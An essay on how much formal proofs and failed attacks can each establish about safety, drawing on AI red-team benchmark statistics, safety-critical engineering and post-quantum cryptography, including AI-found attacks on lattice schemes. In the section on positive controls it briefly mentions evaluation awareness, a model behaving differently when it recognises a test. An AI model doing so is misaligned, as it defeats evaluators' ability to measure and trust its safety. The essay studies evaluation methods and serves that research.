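# Formal guarantees and failed attacks as evidence for safety claims

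## What a proof and a failed attack can each establish

A safety claim about a computer system states that some kind of failure will not happen. It might state that nobody can read an encrypted message without the key, that a program never corrupts its memory, or that a chatbot gives no useful help with building a weapon. Two kinds of evidence commonly support such claims. A guarantee is a proved statement that a property holds for every input or every attacker within a stated model. A null result means that people tested or attacked the system to find the failure and did not find it. Cryptography and safety-critical engineering have decades of experience with both. AI developers so far rely mostly on null results. They test an AI model before release, often by red-teaming, in which people or other programs try to provoke harmful behaviour, and publish how rarely the attempts succeeded.

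A claim that a system is safe against a class of attacks covers every attack in the class, so one successful attack refutes it, while a failed attack rules out only one case among a usually endless number. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. Herley gives a personal example of a six-character lowercase password that had protected an account at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not settle whether the password is any good.

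Failed attacks are still useful evidence. The asymmetry holds for claims that no attack works, but many safety claims are about how often a system misbehaves under some stream of inputs. A run of tests with no misbehavior can constrain that rate quite tightly.

### The parts of a guarantee

Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, describes a formal guarantee as a claim that stated properties hold within a stated model of the system if stated assumptions hold. Relying on the guarantee in practice therefore requires checking the theorem, the assumptions, and whether the model matches the running system. Any difference between the model and the running system is a model-system gap.

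Theorems can be wrong, because mathematicians and proof-checking programs make mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that discovering a faulty proof tells us nothing about the system's real failure rate, which might be anything from very low to very high. They expected better techniques to reduce the problem. Looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that still nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

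A correct theorem can also cover less than its label suggests. In the late 1990s the US standards agency NIST was choosing a new encryption standard, and one candidate, a cipher called DFC, came with "provable" security. The proof showed that, under a certain mathematical model, one component protected the cipher against some forms of attack. NIST's 1999 *Status Report on the First Round* describes a later analysis that applied attacks from outside that model to reduced versions of DFC. The designers conceded that a cipher of this type has to be secure by ordinary judgement even without the proved component, but they still thought the proof added something.

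Those attacks lay outside the threat model, which states the limits on what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, distinguish three meanings of a secure system: it survives the attacks people actually make on it over some period, it can survive every possible attack, or it can survive every attack open to somebody with specified computing power and means of observation. A proof can establish only the third, but outsiders who hear "proved secure" tend to think of the second. If a threat model wrongly assumes that attackers cannot do something, a successful attack exposes the error, as Herley notes, but no observation can show that a model has credited attackers with a power they will never have.

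A proof about a model does not establish that the model matches the real system. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of row-hammer, a hardware attack in which a program alters memory cells it has no access to by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Formal models of software assume that a cell changes only when something writes to it, so theorems about those models remain true even though real machines are vulnerable. Other assumptions become apparent only when a reader works through the definitions. The same paper discusses a proof that one process on an ARM processor cannot leak information to another. The processor model, about 7,000 lines of code, records registers, memory and a few other pieces of state, but not time. The theorem therefore does not cover an attacker who measures how long an operation takes.

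A proof "concentrates doubt on the assumptions", as Herley and van Oorschot (2017) put it in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*. That can be very useful. Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method by which two parties agree on a secret over an open line, rests on a small set of well-understood assumptions, which helped researchers work out where the weakness in its implementations probably lay after reports that the US National Security Agency had compromised it.

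Whether a real system meets a proof's assumptions is an empirical question, and one can sometimes estimate the probability that it does. Littlewood and Strigini take from fault-tolerant engineering the idea of estimating this probability and, to be cautious, counting the system as failed whenever an assumption does not hold. If a flawless proof rests on an assumption that holds with probability 0.99, the proof by itself supports 99% confidence in its conclusion. In cryptography, the evidence for an assumption is largely that people have tried to break it and failed, so confidence in a proof's conclusion can depend on failed attacks.

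### What a clean sheet is worth

A null result is evidence of safety to the extent that an unsafe system would have been unlikely to produce it. The likelihood ratio measures this as the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe. Multiplying the pre-test odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, while a ratio of 0.1 turns even odds into one to ten.

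The simplest case is a series of n independent trials with no failures. If the system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives, for small p, np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

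Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, has 520 prompts. If a model answers none of them harmfully, we can be 95% confident that its harm rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%, or one in 174. This rules out a harm rate of one in fifty, but it helps much less with rarer failures. Suppose the harm rate is either 0.1% or half that, 0.05% (a halving is the improvement that safety reports most often claim). A model with the higher rate would give no harmful answers to 520 prompts 59% of the time, and a model with the lower rate 77% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.59 divided by 0.77, or about 0.77, so someone who started at even odds would lower their probability for the higher rate from 50% to 44%.

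The same calculation gives a very different result at higher harm rates, and Kaur uses this to argue against critics who regard safety benchmarks as close to worthless. When comparing a harm rate of 1% with one of 0.5%, a result of no harmful responses to 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, which reduces even odds on the 1% rate to roughly 1 to 14. The table gives Kaur's figures for how many independent prompts, all without a harmful response, it takes to shift the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate.

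| Harm rate in question | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How large a shift in the odds is enough depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay needs the hundredfold column. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the largest feasible benchmark. At that size, a run with no harmful responses cannot even halve the odds if the harm rate in question is below about one in 72,000. The size limit is an assumption about budgets, and a benchmark of ten million prompts would lower that threshold by a factor of a hundred. Writing ten million independent prompts may be harder than paying to run them.

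Kaur compares the evidence from zero failures in 520 answers with the evidence from exactly one. When the question is whether a model's harm rate is 1% or half that, zero failures carry about 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure (3.8 bits against 2.8, where one bit doubles or halves the odds). Both results favor the lower rate, because a model with a 1% harm rate should give about five harmful answers in 520, and a model with half that rate two or three. By Kaur's formulas, one failure in 520 counts against the model only when the higher of the two rates is below about 0.27%, and it outweighs zero failures only below about 0.13%. The gap then grows quickly as the rate falls. At 0.1%, one failure carries 1.7 times as much evidence as zero failures, and at 0.001%, about 266 times as much.

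The asymmetry between successful and failed attacks again applies fully when the question is whether a model can do something at all. One reproduced harmful answer practically settles that question, apart from the chance of a false alarm, while finding none leaves it about as open as before.

All of these figures require independent trials, but benchmark authors tend to write prompts in families, using templates and paraphrases. A model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1 within them, the standard correction divides the sample size by 3.4. The 520 prompts then carry roughly as much information as 153 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.57% to around 2%. The prompts may also differ from those the model meets in use, and without an argument linking the two, a perfect benchmark score places no bound on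 harm in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with about 9,000 real user queries and found a clear separation. But Kaur acknowledges that this leaves open how close the benchmarks are to real attackers' prompts, which is the comparison that matters for catastrophic misuse.

### Campaigns, elicitation rates and positive controls

Skilled testers adjust each attempt based on the last answer, so counting every attempt as a separate trial is a mistake. An expert who sends a hundred messages this way has run one trial, because the messages all depend on each other and on one person's ideas. Another trial requires restarting the whole procedure with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Kaur considers counting each message as a trial the most likely way for an evaluator to abuse the framework in their own favour.

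Even for fixed prompts, the measured rate of harm depends on whether testers count prompts or responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, one of its early chatbots, reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. The rate per response would be more useful because users receive individual responses.

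For a campaign, the quantity that replaces the harm rate per prompt is the elicitation rate: the chance that the procedure exposes a failure, given that the failure exists. Call it q₁. The evaluator also needs q₀, the chance that the same procedure turns up something harmful in a system whose risk is in fact acceptable. A campaign that finds nothing then has the likelihood ratio

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

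If an attack campaign breaks unsafe systems with probability 0.9 and acceptable ones with probability q₀ = 0.1, its failure divides the odds that a system is unsafe by nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that one campaign. If q₀ is instead 0.85, a failure multiplies the odds by two thirds, about 0.58 bits, and a 50% probability that the system is unsafe falls only to 40%. The second attack is just as good at breaking unsafe systems, but it also breaks most acceptable ones, so its failure is mostly luck and barely distinguishes the two. An attack success rate, the share of a given attack's attempts that succeed, leaves out q₀, and there are also doubts about whether such rates are comparable between systems.

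The formula also limits how much one failed campaign can lower the odds that a system is unsafe. Even if q₀ is zero, the likelihood ratio cannot fall below 1 − q₁, the procedure's miss rate. If a team would miss a third of unsafe systems, its failed campaign can at best cut those odds to a third of their previous value.

The rates above are hypothetical values that Kaur chose to show the structure. Measuring q₁ requires a positive control, a system known to have the failure, so that testers can count how often their procedure finds it. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. Without that rate, a reader cannot weigh the null result at all. The rate measured on a control can also be too high for the real target if the target behaves differently when it recognises a test (evaluation awareness) and the control does not. Estimating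 q₀ is even harder because it requires a system that testers already have good reason to consider acceptable.

Compiler testing offers a null result with something close to proper controls. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, and its developers proved that it translates correctly. Csmith, a tool by the researcher John Regehr, stress-tests compilers with randomised techniques, and in 2011 Regehr reported 325 bugs in various C compilers. *The HACMS program*, a 2017 account of a US research programme on verified software, reports that Csmith found bugs in CompCert's front end, which the proof did not then cover, and in its hardware model, which the proof assumed was correct. Csmith found none in the middle stages, where every other compiler tested had bugs, and about six CPU-years of searching turned up no program that the repaired CompCert translated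 wrongly. The other compilers served as positive controls. Csmith's failure to find bugs in CompCert's middle stages is informative because it had found them in the same stages of every other compiler tested.

### Failures too rare to test for

Safety engineers ran into the limits of clean test records long before AI developers did. The usual requirement for critical systems in civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is less extreme than it may seem, because at that rate a fleet of a thousand aircraft flying for thirty years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, according to a calculation Littlewood and Strigini cite.

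In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. That target is ten times stricter than one failure per billion hours (about 114,000 years). With ten copies of the system running side by side, testers would wait 114,155 years on average for the first failure. With ten thousand copies they would still wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a decent estimate of the failure rate.

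Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by reasoning about an observer's beliefs. If an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate has watched a system run for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it survives a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another thousand. To give it an even chance of lasting another billion, the observer must already have watched it run without failure for a billion. A strong prior belief in the system's reliability would raise the probability, but the result would then depend almost entirely on that belief. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to arrive at a median time to failure of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing essentially has to believe in that figure from the start.

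Redundancy can yield an estimated failure rate too low to measure directly. For example, three teams could write the same program separately, with the computer following the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli object that this estimate depends entirely on independence, which would itself take an impossible amount of testing to establish. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures really occur once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than independence implies. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption on 27 versions of one program with a million inputs, and found that joint failures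 were far more frequent than independence allows. Anyone who multiplies together the failure rates of several safeguards on an AI model is making the same assumption.

The limit does not apply to every system, because it depends on how many inputs a system handles. Butler and Finelli's own figures include a system that receives one input a day. If testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing that system to the same target takes 1.3 years. They set such cases aside because systems this slow are usually not real-time systems, which were their subject. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every one. Littlewood and Strigini, in their 2011 retrospective, denied ever having proposed a fixed numerical limit and granted that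 cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the apparatus that runs the tests and the "oracle" that marks each output right or wrong are reliable, since a mistaken oracle can pass a bad system any number of times.

### Safety cases and alignment properties

Decisions about whether to deploy a system rarely rest on one proof or one test. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* (2010) describes the usual parts of such a case as claims that break down into sub-claims, evidence, and arguments that link the evidence to the claims. A formal guarantee and a failed attack can both serve as evidence in the same case, but how much they support together is an open problem. Kaur works out how much weight a single source of evidence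 carries, but not how to combine sources. Littlewood and Strigini, writing about safety-critical software in 1993, found that people mostly combined such evidence informally and often unconvincingly.

An alignment property is a claim about what an AI system aims at or would do, for instance that it does not deceive its developers. Such a claim also covers situations that nobody has staged, and someone has to define it precisely before anyone can prove or test it. Böhme calls this step operationalization, which means turning a broad security property into a concrete one that a machine can check. An attacker may then violate the broad property without violating the concrete one. For example, a model could avoid every false statement and still mislead its developers.

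## Post-quantum encryption: proofs that rest on failed attacks

Public-key encryption lets two people who have never met exchange secrets over a channel that others can read. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and keeps secret a second key, which is needed to decrypt those messages. A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the systems behind most internet traffic. Nobody has built one, but an eavesdropper can store messages now and read them once somebody does. NIST has therefore run contests for post-quantum schemes, which run on ordinary computers and are meant to resist both ordinary and quantum attacks.

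Designers usually support a post-quantum encryption scheme with a security reduction, a proof that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. The proof does not establish that the problem is hard.

### From a successful attacker to a solved problem

A reduction starts with a game that defines exactly what "nobody can read the message" means. In the simplest version, a referee flips a coin, encrypts the result as a single bit, and gives the attacker the encrypted bit and the public key. The attacker then has to name the bit. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the attacker's advantage is its winning rate minus one half. An advantage of 0.5 means the attacker reads every message. A scheme is secure in this sense if every attacker with a realistic amount of computing power has an advantage close to zero. No one can check all those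 attackers one at a time, so the proof takes an arbitrary successful attacker and uses it to build another algorithm.

The learning-with-errors problem (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, is a good example. The secret is a list of n whole numbers, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number q. The public sees many linear equations about the secret, each slightly wrong. For example, if the secret is (3, 5) and q is 17, then 4·3 + 2·5 = 22 leaves a remainder of 5, but the published equation gives 6. If the equations were exact, school algebra would easily recover the secret. But the usual method of adding and subtracting equations also combines their errors, which grow until they hide the answer.

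Regev's encryption scheme uses m of these noisy equations as the public key. To encrypt a bit, the sender adds up a random selection of them and, if the bit is 1, also adds about q/2 to the right-hand side. To decrypt, the owner of the secret computes what the right-hand side should have been and compares it with the one received. A small difference is only accumulated error and means the bit is 0, while a difference near q/2 means it is 1.

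Now suppose that somebody has a program that wins the game with advantage ε. The proof uses it to tell noisy equations about a secret from equations whose right-hand sides are purely random:

1. The solver receives m equations of unknown origin.
2. It gives them to the attacker's program as if they were a public key, along with a random bit encrypted under that key.
3. If the program names the bit correctly, the solver answers "noisy equations". Otherwise it answers "random".

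When the equations are genuine noisy equations, the program sees a real encryption and guesses the bit correctly with probability ½ + ε. When they are random, the encryption contains almost no information about the bit, so the program does almost no better than guessing. This is because there are 2ᵐ possible selections of equations and only qⁿ⁺¹ possible totals, so if m is large enough, the totals are spread almost evenly and a shift of q/2 makes no detectable difference. The solver therefore answers "noisy equations" more often when the equations are noisy than when they are random, and repeating the procedure on fresh equations turns this small gap into near certainty.

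The same trick then recovers the secret. The solver guesses a value g for the secret's first number. In each equation, it adds a random r to the first coefficient and r·g to the right-hand side. If the guess is right, both sides change by the same amount and the equation is still genuine. If the guess is wrong and q is prime, the right-hand side becomes random. The solver can tell the two cases apart, so it finds each of the secret's n numbers in at most q guesses.

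Regev also showed that a solver for randomly chosen LWE problems would give a quantum algorithm for approximating short distances in every lattice of the corresponding dimension. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker who breaks random keys would thus have solved even the worst cases of a much-studied geometric problem. In *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, Chen (2024) claimed a fast quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE and derived from it fast algorithms for lattice problems where nobody had known even a moderately fast one.

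Solving LWE by way of an attacker can take far more computing than the attack itself. With n = 500, q = 3,000 and an attacker whose advantage is one in a thousand, the solver may need 1.5 million tests, each requiring around a million runs of the attack to distinguish such a slight bias from a fair coin. If the attack takes a day, the solver needs about four billion years of computing. The theorem excludes the one-day attack only if LWE at that size takes longer than that to solve, so a correct reduction can provide very little assurance about a particular key size.

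This is an ongoing dispute over ML-KEM, the NIST standard that browsers and messaging apps increasingly use to agree on keys. *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a cr.yp.to blog post by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, takes issue with a defender of ML-KEM who had cited its reduction as an advantage that RSA never had. The defender conceded that the reduction is asymptotic, meaning that it describes how the problem's difficulty grows with its size, not how difficult the problem is at any given size.

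### The assumption underneath

The one-time pad is an old method of encryption whose security doesn't depend on a hard problem. The two parties share a random string of bits as long as the message, and the sender flips each message bit wherever the pad has a 1. For any encrypted text and any message of the same length, exactly one pad connects them, and all pads are equally likely. The encrypted text is therefore equally probable whatever the message was, so the attacker's advantage is exactly zero, even with unlimited computing power. The proof assumes that the pad is random and secret and that nobody uses it twice, since combining two texts encrypted with the same pad cancels the pad and leaves the two messages mixed together. A bigger problem in practice is that the parties must deliver a secret as long as everything they will ever say. Schneier (2026) writes in *Will AI Break Cryptography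 This Week?* that one-time pads replace the easy problem of designing an algorithm with the much harder ones of managing keys and guarding them physically.

Public-key encryption avoids the delivery problem but relies on an unproved assumption, such as that the learning with errors (LWE) problem is hard to solve. Anyone can check a proposed LWE secret quickly, so a proof that no fast method finds it would also prove that P differs from NP, the best-known open question in computer science. Cryptographers believe that LWE is hard because many people have tried to solve it efficiently and failed. Hundreds of schemes can rely on the same problem, so every attempt to solve it tests all of them.

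Some of the attempts failed in public. In April 2024, Chen's paper claimed a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems. Chen withdrew the claim within about ten days, after a bug turned up, according to Aaronson's *That IACR preprint* (2024). In August 2026, Daniel Simon announced another such algorithm. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry then proved that the algorithm discards information it needs, so no repair of Simon's analysis could save it. A bug in one paper is little evidence of whether the next attempt will fail. The second refutation is stronger evidence because it rules out a whole approach, although only that one.

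### SIKE

In 2011 David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed SIDH, a key exchange built on elliptic curves. Maps called isogenies connect the curves in an enormous network. Two parties each take a secret walk through the network from the same starting curve and publish the curve they reach. An eavesdropper sees both ends of each walk and has to find the route. To let the two walks combine into one shared secret, each party also publishes where the isogenies in its walk send a few public points. This reveals some information about the secret, but for a decade nobody could use it to break the scheme with its proposed parameters.

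SIKE, the version of SIDH that its designers entered in the NIST contest, was one of nine candidates for key exchange left in the third round. Costello's *The Case for SIKE*, written in 2021 for SIDH's tenth anniversary, set out the argument for trusting it. Costello belonged to the SIKE team and declared a "strong partisan bias", but the argument was serious. Other hard problems had fared badly in their first ten years. Three years after Diffie and Hellman proposed the first public-key system, a new algorithm would have broken their original key sizes. The designers of the lattice scheme NTRU had to enlarge its keys before their paper was published. SIDH had lost no security in its first ten years. Closer study had shown that the best known attack was harder to carry out than SIDH's designers thought, because it needed more memory than exists in the world, so the team had made SIKE's keys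 smaller.

Bernstein wrote in 2020 that SIKE "scares me for being too new". Costello replied that the age of a problem matters less than how long its best attack has gone without improvement, and judged SIKE to be off to "a better start than any other public key problem". Two mathematicians, Chloe Martindale and Lorenz Panny, had written up a range of failed attacks, which Costello took as evidence that clever people were trying to break SIKE. There were also prizes of $5,000 and $50,000 for breaking two deliberately weakened versions.

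NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round on 5 July 2022, according to Castryck and Decru's slides on their attack, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2023). They had posted the attack, which needed no quantum computer, by the end of that month. *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022), a message to NIST's discussion list, quotes the running times from the first version of the attack. The two prize challenges took about four and six minutes, and SIKEp434, the smallest version of SIKE meant for real use, took about 62 minutes on a single processor core. The attack also broke the three larger versions, in about 2, 8 and 20 hours according to *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022). A later version of the attack code broke SIKEp434 in about ten minutes.

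The attack combined the auxiliary points with a theorem about pairs of elliptic curves that Ernst Kani had published in 1997 for reasons unrelated to encryption. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* reports that a second team independently found an attack of the same kind, although one member of that team had been working with Castryck and Decru on a related project. The second team also included Martindale and Panny, who had catalogued the failed attacks.

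SIKE's reduction was still correct. Breaking SIKE was as hard as solving the SIDH problem, but the SIDH problem turned out to be easy.

Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for an observer with no prior opinion, ten years without a successful attack give an even chance of ten more, and a one in four chance of thirty more. Medical records and state secrets often need thirty years of protection, so even taken at face value, the decade of failed attacks was not strong evidence that the encryption would protect them for long enough.

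The record of failed attacks on SIDH also came from a fairly small group of people. Costello guessed that the people able to sketch the idea behind LWE outnumbered those who could do the same for SIDH by orders of magnitude, and he regarded this as a more serious obstacle than SIKE's youth. The comparison with other problems' first decades is a weak positive control. It shows that cryptanalysts tend to find weaknesses in new problems, but different people found those weaknesses using different mathematics, so it is little evidence of how likely the specialists who studied SIDH were to find a weakness if one existed.

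Much of the reassuring work also studied the wrong attack. The analysis that allowed smaller keys estimated, more and more accurately, the computation needed for a general-purpose search that ignores the auxiliary points and that no attacker would need. The cryptographer Chris Peikert, quoted in StatNano (2022), noted that a serious break usually comes early or after a series of partial ones, whereas attacks on SIKE went from "essentially no progress" to a total break. That is true of the settings SIKE used, but from 2017 on, Christophe Petit and others had been using the auxiliary points to break variants in which one secret walk is much longer than the other. Costello discussed those attacks and observed, correctly at the time, that they did not work against SIKE, so a count of successful attacks on SIKE itself would have missed the trend.

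### Structured lattices in 2026

SIKE's failure left lattices as the main foundation of post-quantum encryption. Schemes based on plain LWE need large keys because every equation has its own random coefficients. The NIST standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA (the second is for digital signatures) save space by using structured lattices, in which an algebraic rule generates many equations from a few blocks of numbers. The best practical attacks did not use this regularity, but whether it could help an attacker was always an open question. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalls asking colleagues in 2022 why they would "dance on the ledge" rather than accept larger keys, and never getting a fully convincing answer.

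HAWK, a candidate for digital signatures, was the first structured scheme weakened by an AI model. It relied on a different lattice problem from ML-KEM. In May 2026, it was the only lattice scheme among the nine candidates that reached the third round of NIST's additional signature contest (The Hacker News, 2026). *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a talk given that August, says that HAWK's proofs "became more rigorous" over the years while the concrete evidence of hardness underlying them "became less clean".

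In July Anthropic announced that one of its researchers, working with the model Claude Mythos Preview, had found a weakness in HAWK. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that the work took about 60 hours, mostly without human direction, and used about $100,000 of computing. Two years of expert review had missed the flaw. The model found a hidden symmetry that roughly halves the effective key strength. For a small test version, this reduced the work of recovering a key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, which takes a few hours. Full-size HAWK still could not be broken in practice. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, puts its new security level at no more than 108 bits, and possibly as low as 81, against a target of 128. Birch reports that the designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme.

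Two people had already shown that such a symmetry would be dangerous if it existed, but they had not found one. The cryptographer Matthew Green stresses in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of familiar tools. This lowers the value of the earlier reviews more than an attack based on a new idea would have, because the reviewers could have found this one.

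The larger result came on 30 November. Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, for several structured lattice problems, including some versions of the one behind ML-KEM. Two numbers describe the size of such a lattice: the degree n, which is the length of each block, and the rank k, which is the number of blocks. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, gives the running time as roughly

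n^(poly(k) · log n),

where poly(k) stands for some fixed polynomial in k. For a fixed k this is quasi-polynomial: it grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than the exponential 2ⁿ. Cryptographers had expected something much closer to the exponential.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256, so n^(log n), with logarithms to base 2, is 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴. An attack that needed only 2⁶⁴ operations would be alarming. But the exponent also contains constants and the polynomial in k, and a factor of 16 there is enough to turn 2⁶⁴ into 2¹⁰²⁴. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need vastly fewer operations and are still far out of reach. The new speed-up also applies as n grows, whereas the standards reach their higher security levels by raising k and leaving n at 256. Ryan (2026), in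 *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore advised anyone using the standards to do nothing for now, since a hasty change of keys or algorithms is riskier than the attack.

Opinion shifted once people could read the paper. Before its release, Aaronson wrote that the structured problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a more careful update, according to which the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether somebody can improve how the resources needed for the attack grow with k. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon but leaves open whether they will reduce the resources needed to break real systems. Anthropic said that the result lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*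 (Otto, 2026) reports that the company still ranks them among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

The defender of ML-KEM whom Bernstein criticised in June had also argued that no known attack used the structure to outperform general methods at the sizes in use. That is still true, but it is less reassuring now that an attack exploiting the structure exists and only the amount of computation it needs at those sizes keeps it from outperforming general methods.

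### "Meaningful evidence"

In the same research, Anthropic reported no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, the kind that Regev's scheme is based on. Theorems in three companion papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. In its statement, CIRG called this "meaningful evidence" that mainstream systems of that type will resist quantum attack.

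The judgement seems fair, and it combines a proof and a failed attack. The failure carries some weight because the models had just found a new attack on structured versions of the same problem, so they were clearly capable of finding something. But this is an imperfect control. Structured lattices give an attacker extra structure to exploit, so we can't infer from success on them how likely the models were to succeed on the harder, unstructured ones. An outsider also can't tell how much effort went into the failed attack. The press release could have said the same thing if the models had spent a week on structured lattices and an afternoon on the others. CIRG evidently saw the problem, because it asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each.

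CIRG mentions separate recent work that uses OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to attack structured lattices on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. The hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how long it takes to solve a basic logic problem, had also been a hardness assumption, and many theorems relied on it.

Five days after the lattice papers, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. According to the statement, the flaws are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They are unrelated to the lattice papers, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government but are withholding the methods,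 so outsiders can assess this claim even less well than the lattice papers. They did not name the algorithms, but they advise moving to the post-quantum standards faster, so the weaknesses are presumably in older public-key systems. Both companies brought the move of their own systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, and that decision is more persuasive evidence than the statement's wording.

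So users heard in one week that the old systems have secret flaws and that confidence in the new ones had slipped. The advice to switch still makes sense because, as CIRG points out, a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack requires.

### What a stronger attacker does to an old record

The joint statement calls testing systems this way best practice, because they "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". But future attackers will have machines like these, which past attackers lacked.

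Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scheme starts with a 50% chance of having a serious flaw, and that the experts who studied it for ten years had an 80% chance of finding such a flaw. If they found none, the probability of a flaw falls to 17%. The arrival of a stronger attacker doesn't change that figure, because the mathematics is the same, but it raises the chance that someone will find the flaw if there is one. Now suppose the attacker finds flaws in other schemes that the same experts had passed, which suggests that their true success rate was closer to 50%. At that rate, their failure to find a flaw in this scheme lowers the probability only to 33%. If the attacker then searches this scheme too, would catch 80% of the flaws the experts missed, and finds nothing, the probability drops to 9%, below the earlier estimate of 17%.

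Events in 2026 gave some reason to lower estimates of the experts' success rate. In the 2020 post that called SIKE too new, Bernstein counted only three surviving candidates in the NIST contest that had lost no security since it began: SIKE, Classic McEliece and SPHINCS+. People without AI broke SIKE. McEliece, an encryption scheme from 1978, lasted until August 2026, when researchers who acknowledged help from AI published an attack. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, preliminary estimates put the computation needed to find a key below NIST's security thresholds. HAWK had been broken a month earlier. But these are successes that made the news. Without a list of the schemes that AI models attacked and failed to break, nobody can say how often they beat the experts.

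How far the lesson extends depends on the kind of cipher, and specialists disagree about this. Schneier quotes Ian Cassells, a wartime codebreaker, who called cryptography "a mixture of mathematics and muddle". Public-key systems need clean mathematical structure so that the private key can undo what the public key does, but a mathematically gifted attacker can exploit that structure. Symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share one key, don't need it, so designers can add as much muddle as they like. By this reasoning, Schneier ranks lattices as easier targets than RSA, which mathematicians have studied for much longer, and places elliptic curves in between.

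Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal and claims no expertise in mathematics, makes a related argument about factoring, the problem behind RSA. In comments that Schneier reproduces, he suggests that AI models owe many of their results to connecting fields that human specialists keep apart. Factoring is simple to state and has been famous for centuries, so anyone who made a relevant advance in another field would probably have noticed that it applied. SIKE fits this account because it had few specialists and the mathematics needed to break it came from a neighbouring field. On this view, the strength of failed attacks as evidence depends on how many different kinds of people would have recognised an attack, as well as on how long they looked. A joint statement that names no algorithms cannot settle whether factoring deserves this confidence.

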